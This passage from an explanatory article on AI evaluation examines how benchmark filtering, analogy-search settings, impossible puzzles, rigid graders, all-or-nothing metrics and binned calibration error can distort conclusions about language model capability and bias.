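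On the finished exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. Phan and colleagues say that the low scores are "partially by design", but also present them as evidence of a large gap between models and human experts. These four models' scores are poor evidence of such a gap, because the filter would have produced low scores even if the models had failed very few of the questions submitted. Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempts to stump the models, and only about 13,000 questions succeeded. Some attempts were probably revisions of earlier questions, so we can't convert these numbers into an accuracy rate, but the models evidently answered most of the experts' first questions correctly.

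The filter seems to have affected comparisons between models less. On questions without images, o3-mini scored 13.4% and o1 scored 7.8%, and the filter may have widened that gap because it included o1 but not o3-mini. But Grok 2, which the filter also left out, scored only 3.2% on those questions, less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro. Being left out apparently gave little advantage to a model of about that strength.

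By August 2026, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* listed Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 54.9%. If newer models had gained only because they weren't used in the filter, they should have scored about as low as Grok 2. Most of the rise must have another cause, most obviously that the models are better. Some models may also have trained on the published questions. Phan and colleagues keep a private set to check for this.

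The filter can also increase the share of questions with wrong official answers. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 30 have a wrong official answer, and the models solve 80% of the other 970. The filter removes those 776 and keeps 194 sound questions. It also keeps all 30 flawed ones, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. The share of flawed questions rises from 3% to 13%.

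Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes. After two rounds of auditing, they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the official answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found a similar figure for physics, where 16 of 99 closely reviewed questions had official answers that were wrong or physically impossible.

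A disputed answer may still be correct, since the question's author may know something the reviewer does not. In a group of biology, chemistry and health questions, 25% were flagged when one dissenting expert was enough, and 18% after a fuller review. If the answers to all of the disputed 15.4% of questions were wrong, a perfect model would score only about 85%, and a model that scored 55.5% would have solved about 66% of the remaining questions.

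### Bowman on underclaiming

The computer scientist Samuel Bowman thinks that researchers too often describe language models as less capable than they are, partly in reaction to hype. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) gives adversarial tests as one of its main examples. If a model makes any errors, someone can collect them into a test on which it scores 0%. A careful human annotator sometimes disagrees with the majority about what a sentence implies, and would also score 0% on a test made up of those cases.

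Bowman found papers that cited such results without mentioning how the questions had been chosen. One used results from an adversarial test to claim that language models ignore negation. Other papers applied old results to new models. In 2017, Jia and Liang showed that adding a distracting sentence to a passage caused the reading systems of the time to make many errors. The best of them scored 39 out of 100 on one version of the test, and by 2019 a newer model scored 69. A 2020 paper still cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

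Bowman worries that underclaiming will make real warnings less credible. A company that can see its system working has little reason to trust researchers who say the system understands nothing, and may then ignore them when they say it discriminates. Underestimating current models also makes it harder to prepare for more capable ones.

Bowman concludes that absolute scores on adversarial tests are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". That is right if the score is meant to show how often a model fails in general, because the filter removed the successes. But it is too strong for claims about the questions in the test. GPT-3's answer about the mirror was false however the researchers found the question, and the paraphrases showed that such failures did not depend on exact wording. A model that had no part in the selection can also be scored fairly on a hard test if the official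 answers are right. Claude Fable 5's 55.5% is a reasonable measure of its performance on those 2,500 questions, though not on expert questions in general.

### Analogies that could not return "doctor"

In the prime-number test and the filtered benchmarks, the analyst selected the questions. In research on gender bias in *word embeddings*, the problem was software that excluded some of the answers. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, learned from the words that tend to appear near it, so words with similar uses have similar lists. Researchers found they could complete analogies by doing arithmetic on these lists. If you start with "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", the search returns "queen".

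The same arithmetic produced stereotypes. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi et al., 2016) takes its title from one and gives "doctor" for men and "nurse" for women as another. People have often cited such analogies as proof that embeddings absorb human prejudice.

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that the standard software never returns a word from the query. To complete "man is to doctor as woman is to X", it looks for the word X with the highest value of:

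cos(X, woman) − cos(X, man) + cos(X, doctor)

Here cos measures how similar two words' lists are and is at most 1. "Man" and "woman" have similar lists, so the first two terms often nearly cancel. The third term is highest for "doctor" itself, but the software skips "doctor" and returns the next-best word. Nissim and colleagues removed this restriction and repeated the searches on a widely used embedding trained on news articles.

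| Query | Input words barred | Input words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man : doctor, woman : X | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : doctor, she : X | nurse | doctor |
| man : computer programmer, woman : X | homemaker | computer programmer |

The failure to return "doctor" was therefore not evidence of bias. Nor does the search show fairness by returning "doctor" once the restriction is removed, because the unrestricted search tends to repeat an input word even when that is clearly wrong. For example, it completes "man is to king as woman is to X" with "king". When Nissim and colleagues allowed the input words, accuracy on a standard set of analogies with known answers fell from 74% to 21%. They describe the new answers as "arguably less biased", which overstates what the unrestricted search shows.

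The restricted search still provides some information because it excludes "computer programmer" but not other technical jobs, so the answer "homemaker" needs an explanation. "Gynecologist" is harder to interpret. It may reflect a belief about which doctors are women, or just that gynecologists treat women. When Nissim and colleagues replaced "woman" with "dog" in the unrestricted search, the answer was "veterinarian", which suggests that the embedding sometimes matches doctors to their patients.

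Bolukbasi and colleagues had also developed a method that looks for pairs of words that differ in the same direction as "he" and "she". With this method, "doctor" still led to "nurse" after Nissim and colleagues allowed the input words. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula gives a pair a score of zero if both words are "doctor". The neutral answer therefore almost never gets the highest score, even though it is allowed.

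The answers also depended on the analyst's settings. Bolukbasi and colleagues searched only the 50,000 most common words, which excluded "gynecologist", at number 51,839. With their settings, the answer to "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" was "midwife". Nissim and colleagues got "gynecologist" by enlarging the vocabulary, "nurse" by shrinking it, and "doctors" by shrinking it and requiring the two words in a pair to be more alike.

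Researchers who expect to find bias can also choose from a long list of answers. Nissim and colleagues describe a 2019 paper by Manzini and colleagues that reported the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". Manzini's team had accidentally entered the query backwards, and had actually found "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". They corrected the mistake in later versions, but some of the answers they reported were far from the top of the list, including one with an average position of 7,172.

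Nissim and colleagues do not dispute that embeddings contain human biases, and they cite evidence that does not depend on completing analogies. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) measured associations between words and compared their results with the numbers of men and women in different jobs. Garg and colleagues (2018) used embeddings to trace gender and ethnic stereotypes over 100 years. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found that methods meant to remove gender bias from embeddings mostly hid it, so an embedding may stop producing "nurse" for "she" and still contain the association behind that answer.

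## Puzzles, scoring rules and metrics

Many tests give a language model credit only if every part of its answer is correct, or if the answer exactly matches a stored text, so a model that makes small mistakes can score zero. In 2025 this problem became central to a public argument about whether AI models can solve puzzles by reasoning.

### Four puzzles and a collapse

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested *reasoning models*, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The researchers, several of whom had worked on GSM-Symbolic, chose four puzzles because they could make each one harder without changing its rules.

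| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
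| Blocks World | Rearrange *n* stacked blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack | roughly proportional to *n* |

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. Each model had 25 attempts at each size of each puzzle. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that models produce. A program checked every move, and a single illegal move counted as failure.

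On small puzzles, the ordinary models did about as well as the reasoning models, or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones every model's success rate fell to nearly zero. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Their reasoning grew longer as the puzzles grew, then shortened as they neared collapse, although they mostly had plenty of tokens left. Putting a solution procedure in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

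### Crossings that nobody could make

The clearest mistake was in River Crossing. For puzzles with more than three pairs, the researchers used a boat that holds three people. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that six or more pairs cannot cross in that boat, yet the program marked every model wrong for failing to do it. A perfect reasoner would also have scored 0%, so these puzzles, like the test of GPT-4 that contained only primes, could not distinguish a good reasoner from a bad one.

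Lawsen adds that the models lost points for correctly recognizing that the puzzles were unsolvable, but gives no example of a model that did so.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs. They explain that a boat for four would change the structure of the puzzle, but do not say outright that the earlier puzzles had no solution. They also point out that most of their models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 crossings. This is a good reply, because although the impossible puzzles don't test the models' ability, they cannot explain failures on a puzzle that has a solution.

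In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the test using only solvable puzzles and gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 10 attempts at each. It had little trouble with two or three pairs and a boat for two, so the earlier failures with three pairs were not common to all reasoning models. It struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three. With a boat for four, it reliably took 100 pairs across.

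The success with 100 pairs is little evidence of planning, because a boat for four makes the puzzle easy at any size. Two pairs cross, one pair rows back, and this repeats until everyone is over. No actor ever leaves their own agent, and this takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs. The result does show that a model can follow a simple routine for nearly 200 moves without a mistake. Ten attempts is also a small sample. Even if all 10 succeeded, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate would be 72%.

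Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also make a mistake in explaining why five pairs are so difficult. They write that puzzles with more than five pairs and a boat that holds three are easier because they have more solutions, but by the rule they give earlier in the paper, those puzzles have no solutions.

Lawsen also objected to Blocks World. The prompt quoted in the comment requires the shortest solution, but the program accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest solution can be much harder than finding a reasonably short one. The prompt printed in the revised paper requires only a sequence of moves. Neither side measured how much the wording mattered.

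### One wrong move

Even on solvable puzzles, a model's success rate can collapse as the solutions get longer, with no change in its accuracy per move. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of making *m* moves without an error is *p*^*m*. Each extra disk in Tower of Hanoi doubles the number of moves and adds one, which roughly squares the chance of success. The table shows the chance of success, in percent, for three values of *p*.

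| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73 | 97 | 99.7 |
| 7 | 127 | 28 | 88 | 99 |
| 8 | 255 | 8 | 77 | 97 |
| 10 | 1,023 | less than 0.01 | 36 | 90 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0 | 2 | 66 |

A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would solve most 8-disk puzzles but fail nearly all 12-disk ones. In 25 attempts at 12 disks, it would have about a 66% chance of never succeeding. A chart of its success rate would show a collapse around 10 disks, although its reasoning does not change at that size.

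Some of the original results fit this explanation well. R1 solved 18.2% of the 8-disk puzzles and collapsed at 9 disks. An 18.2% success rate over 255 moves implies about 99.3% accuracy per move, and at that accuracy only about 3% of attempts at 9 disks would succeed.

Other results do not fit a small, constant error rate per move. Shojaee and colleagues report that with 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 moves, which suggests an error rate of about 2.5% per move. At that rate a model would solve only about 46% of 5-disk puzzles, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. The models therefore seem to have made more mistakes per move when there were more disks. Compounding also cannot explain failures on the shortest puzzles unless the error rate is very high. To succeed less than 5% of the time on the 11-move crossing, a model would have to get about 24% of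 its moves wrong.

The researchers also noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10, and took this as a sign of inconsistent reasoning. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because even at a constant error rate, the position of the first error varies between attempts with a standard deviation about as large as its average. If the two figures are averages of 25 attempts, they differ by only a little more than two standard errors.

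In their reply to critics, Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out solution length as the cause of the collapse. They ran R1 at temperature 0 to remove the randomness, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. But even without randomness, if a model's most probable token is wrong at 1% of the moves, those errors add up over a long solution just as random ones do. The experiment rules out random sampling as the main cause, but not compounding errors.

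The test in which models received a solution procedure has a similar problem. If the models knew how to solve Tower of Hanoi but made slips while doing it, explaining the method would probably not help. For Checker Jumping, the prompt contained a search procedure that tries each possible move and backs up when it gets stuck. A model that followed it would still have to search for a solution, so the test did not show whether models could carry out steps already worked out for them.

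### Did the models run out of space?

Lawsen's best-known argument was that the token limit left the models no room to write their answers. The first version of the comment assumed that a model would rewrite the whole list of moves at every step. The output would then grow with the square of the number of moves and reach the 64,000-token limit at about 7 disks, close to where the models failed. Readers objected that the models did not rewrite the list at every step. The first version also gave a figure of 5 tokens per move, but its formula used 10.

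The corrected version counts each move once, at 10 tokens. A solution for 8 disks then takes about 2,550 tokens, one for 12 disks about 41,000, and one for 13 disks about 82,000. Even a model that wrote the full list twice, once in its reasoning and once in its answer, would have room for 11 disks. Limited space therefore explains failures with 13 or more disks, which Shojaee and colleagues have since removed from their results, but not a collapse at 8 disks.

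Lawsen now argues that the models chose to stop early. The evidence is a reply posted on Twitter, in which a model wrote that the pattern continues and that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. But if a model chooses to stop early, the moves listed before that point should be correct. In the original experiment, the first wrong move typically came long before the end of the solution.

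Early stopping is a better explanation for the shorter reasoning on large puzzles. Compounding errors cannot explain it, because a model that wrote out every solution would use more tokens as the number of disks grew, however many mistakes it made. The models' behavior did change near the point of collapse, but that alone does not show they had reached the limit of their capability.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 all did this with "very high accuracy", in fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen doesn't report how many attempts were made or how many succeeded, and acknowledges in a footnote that there were too few trials for a reliable statistical result. The task is a standard programming exercise, so a model could have written the program from memory. Shojaee and colleagues make this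 point when they explain why they did not allow programs. The experiment suggests that the models knew the method, but the original dispute was about whether they could carry it out.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the space argument more directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position it had reached. No reply had to be long, but the model still failed consistently from about 8 disks up. They also had two copies of the model take turns. This worked even worse, with problems starting at 4 disks, mostly because the copies moved disks back and forth without making progress.

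Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that the failures came partly from limits on the models' reasoning, not just on their output. Their experiment is good evidence against the space argument, but splitting up the puzzle does not remove compounding errors, because all 255 moves still have to be right. At 99% accuracy per move, a model would solve 8% of the 8-disk puzzles whether it wrote the moves in one reply or fifty.

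### Later results on long tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied compounding errors with a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a list of words, each with a number. At every step, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If accuracy per step is constant, the number of steps at which the chance of a perfect record falls to *s* is:

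H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a 50% chance of success, this gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. A small improvement in accuracy per step can therefore let a model complete a task ten times as long with the same chance of success.

When models answered without reasoning first, their accuracy per step was not constant. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 steps. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the more mistakes models made at step 100. Even with an error-free record, they did somewhat worse at step 100 than at the start, so the length of the record mattered too.

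Reasoning models did not become less accurate after earlier mistakes, and they could carry out many more steps in one reply: more than 100 for R1, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, and more than 2,100 for GPT-5. Sinha and colleagues argue that researchers should not mistake errors in execution for an inability to reason. Their argument depends partly on whether carrying out a known procedure counts as reasoning, a question that also applies to the arithmetic mistakes in GSM-Symbolic.

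If errors are rare and random, a system can correct them by asking more than once. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this idea to solve Tower of Hanoi with more than a million moves. Their system requested one move at a time and kept asking until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance of choosing the right move is:

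1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If each vote is 99% accurate and the required lead is three votes, the chance of a wrong choice is about one in a million per move. The system would then have a 34% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. With a required lead of four, its chance would be 99%. The researchers found that fairly small models without a reasoning mode were good enough.

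Voting cannot correct a mistake that a model makes every time, so this result shows that the models' mistakes on individual moves were mostly random. It does not show that one model could solve such a puzzle in a single reply, because the researchers had divided the task into steps and the voting system removed most of the errors.

Random mistakes only partly explain the models' failures in Checker Jumping. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the best strategy and asked for one move at a time. With up to 12 disks in Tower of Hanoi, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on any move. In Checker Jumping it was nearly perfect on most moves, but with 12 or more checkers of each color it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern with 15 of each color. Voting failed on these moves because the wrong answer usually won.

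Different models struggled with different moves, so those moves were not simply the hardest parts of the puzzle. When Pushkin and Abbé asked for eight moves at a time on the disputed positions and combined the overlapping answers, o4-mini solved 76% of the puzzles with 13 checkers of each color, and GPT-5.2 solved 80% of those with 17, which take 323 moves each. A constant error rate is a reasonable first approximation for Tower of Hanoi but a poor one for Checker Jumping, where models had specific weaknesses.

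Researchers still report collapses. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models from 2025 on nine puzzles and attributes the sharp drop in performance on Tower of Hanoi to a limit on how well models keep track of the disks. Compounding errors would produce a sharp drop whatever caused them, so the sharpness is not evidence for this explanation, though it may be right. In Blocks World, a newer model showed none of the original pattern. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3.0 Pro kept performing well and that the length of its reasoning grew steadily with the length of the plan.

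### Are models sensitive to wording, or are graders?

The program that graded the puzzle experiments marked correct solutions as correct, but graders for ordinary questions sometimes mark correct answers wrong. Many studies have found that rewording a prompt can change a model's score dramatically, and researchers have usually blamed the model. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that much of the variation came from the graders.

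They tested seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks. Three were multiple-choice tests (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond), and three required written answers (NarrativeQA, MATH and SimpleQA). Each question appeared in 12 versions, which differed in the instructions and answer format but not in content. All models ran with randomness turned off.

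The researchers then graded the same tests in two ways. The traditional way compares the probabilities a model gives to the options in multiple-choice questions, and compares the text of written answers with a stored answer. For the second way, the researchers used Gemini 2.0 Flash to check whether each response meant the same as the correct answer.

On ARC-Challenge, the traditional method gave Gemma 2 scores from 25% to 90%, depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With four options per question, 25% is what guessing would achieve. With the model as grader, the standard deviation was only 0.5 points and the average score was 90%. (Hua and colleagues put the remaining range at 17 points, which must be a mistake, probably for 1.7. Twelve scores with that standard deviation can't be more than about 2.5 points apart.)

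The model rankings also became more stable. The table shows the average correlation between rankings from different prompts, where 1 means the order never changes.

| Test | Traditional grading, four models | Model as grader, same four | Model as grader, all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The fair comparison is between the first two columns, because the traditional method could not grade the other three models. Adding those three raises the correlation for a different reason, which is that they scored well above the original four on ARC-Challenge and so ranked highest whatever the prompt. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the order of those four still changed considerably with the prompt.

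On MATH, the two methods gave almost the same correlation, 0.96. The traditional grader for that test recognizes equivalent formulas, so it seldom rejects a right answer for being written differently. This supports the idea that rigid matching caused the instability elsewhere.

### Can a lenient grader hide real variation?

A grader that accepted every answer would also make scores perfectly stable. To check for this, Hua and colleagues had people grade one model's answers to all 12 versions of 50 questions from each benchmark, or 600 answers per benchmark. The human verdicts closely matched the grader's. On ARC-Challenge, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader instead of Gemini also gave similar average scores. The scores are therefore unlikely to be more stable because the grader was too lenient.

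But a model's score can stay the same while its answers change, for example if rewording a prompt makes it miss five questions it used to get right and get five others right instead. The human graders gave only 73% of questions the same verdict in all 12 versions. The figure was 88% for SimpleQA, 86% for ARC-Challenge and 52% for GPQA Diamond. Since the models ran without randomness, the changes in wording probably caused most of the changes in verdict.

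Hua and colleagues describe these figures as evidence that wording has minimal impact, which seems too strong for GPQA Diamond. Still, the remaining 27% of questions can make the variation look larger than it is, because a single different verdict out of 12 puts a question in that group. If each version independently had a 2.6% chance of changing the verdict, about 27% of questions would have at least one change. The same arithmetic turns a small error rate per move into a collapse on a long puzzle. In reality, the changes are probably concentrated in questions that are hard for the model.

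The corrected results therefore give little reason to worry about prompt wording when comparing average scores on ARC-Challenge, as long as the grader can recognize a right answer. But a model asked a single difficult question may still answer correctly with one wording and incorrectly with another.

### Sudden abilities in larger models

All-or-nothing scoring can also affect comparisons between small and large models. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described *emergent abilities*, which are absent in smaller models and appear in larger ones, often suddenly. These abilities attracted attention partly because a larger model might acquire a dangerous one without warning. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the sudden jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers.

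Suppose a model must produce five tokens, and the chance of getting each one right rises steadily with model size. The table compares two ways of scoring the output.

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

The average number of mistakes falls by one from each row to the next, while the share of perfect answers rises by 3 points, then 14, then 42. On a chart of perfect answers, the ability would seem to appear only in the largest models.

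A small test set exaggerates this effect. A model that gets 0.2% of questions right has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on 50 questions, and a researcher might conclude that it cannot do the task at all. On 1,000 questions, its chance of scoring zero is about 14%.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four sizes of GPT-3, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. The share of fully correct answers jumped with size when the answers were four or five digits long. When the researchers instead counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, the same responses improved steadily with size. On a larger set of questions, even the smallest model scored above chance, showing a weak ability that the original tests were too small to detect.

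The researchers then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests on which others had reported emergent abilities. More than 92% of the reported cases used one of two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when the researchers used the *Brier score*, which measures how far the probabilities are from the right answer. The researchers also made steadily improving image models seem to acquire an ability suddenly, by giving credit only when a model classified several images correctly.

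With so many combinations of tests, metrics and models, some apparent jumps would also occur by chance. Schaeffer and colleagues report at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 families of models for BIG-Bench, which multiply to about 88,000 combinations. They put the total at around a million, but even 88,000 is enough to produce some false positives.

The paper claims only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and it accepts that models may have emergent abilities. It also acknowledges that errors on different tokens are not independent. Schaeffer was less cautious when speaking to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully ruled out emergence.

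All-or-nothing scoring is sometimes appropriate. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, so a user may care only about the share of perfect answers, and that share does rise quickly as models get larger. But it is a mistake to infer that an equally sudden change happened inside the models, or that smaller models had no ability at all.

### Does a threshold remain?

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, replied with evidence from more than 30 models they had trained. They compared the models by *pre-training loss* instead of size. This loss measures how badly a model predicts its training text. Models with the same loss performed about equally well on 12 tests, whatever their size.

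On eight of the tests, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. These four tests were MMLU and C-Eval, which contain multiple-choice exam questions in English and Chinese, and two versions of GSM8K.

To test whether the metric was responsible, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability each model assigned to the correct option. This measure can register even a slight improvement, but it also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold.

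A model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the answers, simply by guessing less confidently. On questions with four options, a model that always puts 100% on a randomly chosen option has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. One that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. The models in Du and colleagues' experiment improved their Brier scores before the threshold but did no better than 0.75, so this improvement may not support Schaeffer and colleagues. The same effect could explain some of the smooth improvement that Schaeffer and colleagues found with LaMDA.

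This is strong evidence that the metric did not create the flat part of the curve on these two tests. It does not establish a sudden jump, because performance rose gradually once the loss had passed the threshold. Du and colleagues define an ability as emergent if it is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss, which does not require the change to be sudden. Schaeffer and colleagues had questioned both suddenness and unpredictability. The reply is more successful on unpredictability, since nobody could have predicted the later improvement from models that were still guessing.

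Du and colleagues did not report continuous metrics for GSM8K. The original argument should apply best there, because a math problem takes several steps and the grader checks only the final answer. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (Son, Ko and Choi, 2025) examined a similar case step by step. Its questions require five to seven steps, such as working out someone's age from Korean forms of address and then finding their zodiac sign. Models trained with less than about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply above that level.

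Son and colleagues used smaller models' results to predict how larger models would do on each step. The predictions were accurate for every step except the last, although in the zodiac questions the last step is only a simple division. The researchers suggest that errors from earlier steps had accumulated. That is plausible, but each type of question had only 50 examples, and a score of 0 out of 50 is compatible with a true accuracy of up to 7%. Checking whether the accuracies on the separate steps multiply to give the final score would test this explanation more directly.

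Other research also suggests that only some jumps are artifacts. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) follows Schaeffer and colleagues' advice to use continuous measurements of a model's internal workings, and still finds abrupt changes. A jump in the share of perfect answers is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change in a model, but a smooth curve on another metric does not rule out such a change.

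## Stated confidence and calibration

Researchers also test whether a model's confidence is a reliable guide to its accuracy. Several recent papers conclude that language models are overconfident, and some compare this with faults that psychologists have reported in people. But the usual measure of calibration shows an error even when a model is perfectly calibrated, and psychologists have long argued about how much of people's apparent overconfidence comes from random error.

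*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes three ways a model can express confidence: the probability it assigns to the words of its answer, the confidence it states when asked, and signs such as hedging. A model may be well calibrated on one of these and badly calibrated on another. The paper also reviews the technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and finds no calibration results in any.

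### Expected calibration error

To measure calibration, an analyst usually sorts a model's answers into groups by confidence, such as 60–70% and 70–80%. In each group, the analyst takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy and ignores its sign. The *expected calibration error* is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

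Here *n_m* is the number of answers in group *m*, and *N* is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 65% right. The gaps are 10 and 5 points, so the error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points.

Because the gaps have no sign, they cannot cancel. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 15 answers with 70% confidence, it will get 10.5 right on average, but it may well get 9 or 12. The lucky and unlucky results average out to 70%, but both count as gaps. For *n* answers with confidence *p*, the expected gap of a perfectly calibrated model is about:

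√(2p(1 − p) / (πn))

If a perfectly calibrated model gives 15 answers at 70% confidence, its accuracy on them will differ from 70% by about 9 points on average (√(0.42/47.1) = 0.094). As confidence rises from 50% to 90%, the average gap falls from 10 points to 6. A test of 150 questions in ten equal groups could therefore show a substantial calibration error in a model that has none.

This is a finite-sample bias. With 150 answers per group at 70% confidence, the expected gap falls to 3 points. Splitting the same answers into more groups increases the bias. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves, for a version of the measure that squares the gaps, that the bias disappears with more data as long as the number of groups grows more slowly than the number of answers.

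An analyst can estimate the null expectation by simulation. The simulation randomly marks each answer right or wrong, using the model's stated confidence as the probability that the answer is right, then calculates the calibration error of the results. The average error over many runs is the error expected from a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidence levels.

*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) reports simulations based on the outputs of image classifiers. The standard measure was most biased when the simulated classifier was perfectly calibrated. An analyst with fewer than 500 answers could reliably detect only calibration errors above 10 points, and needed more than 10,000 answers to detect an error of 2 points. The bias can lead developers to choose the wrong method of fixing a model's confidence. Choosing by the standard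 measure gave the best of three methods for only 3 of 10 classifiers, while choosing by the paper's own measure gave it for 7. The bias was smaller when every group contained the same number of answers.

The bias shrinks when a model really is miscalibrated. If a model states 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, the expected gap in a group of 15 is 20.3 points, barely above the true 20, because luck rarely lifts its accuracy past 90%. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) reports results for the language model DeepSeek-8B on sentences that test for gender stereotypes. The average calibration error was 26.3 points in random samples of 50 sentences and 24.0 in samples of 500. The small samples overstated the error by about 2 points, but most of the measured error was real.

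### Correcting the bias

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, studied a correction that meteorologists had developed. It squares each gap and subtracts an estimate of how much of the result comes from chance:

(accuracy − confidence)² − accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / (n − 1)

If a model gets 12 of 15 answers right with 70% confidence, the squared gap is 0.01. Subtracting the correction, 0.8 × 0.2/14 = 0.0114, gives −0.0014. The group therefore provides no evidence of miscalibration, although the uncorrected gap is 10 percentage points. Corrected values can be negative, so chance errors in different groups can cancel. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with this correction, the number of answers needed for a good estimate grows with the square root of the number of groups instead of the number itself.

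*V-ECE* (2026) describes another approach, which uses separate data to learn whether a model is overconfident or underconfident at each confidence level. The analyst can then keep the signs of the gaps in the main data, so chance errors cancel. If the separate data give the wrong direction for some confidence level, the estimate is too low, but this matters little where the true gap is small.

### Errors that wide groups hide

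Using fewer groups reduces the bias but can hide real miscalibration. Suppose a model is right 72% of the time when it states 62% confidence, and 58% of the time when it states 68%. If the two kinds of answer are equally common and fall in the same group, average confidence and accuracy are both 65%, so the measured gap is zero even though the model's stated confidence is off by 10 points at both levels.

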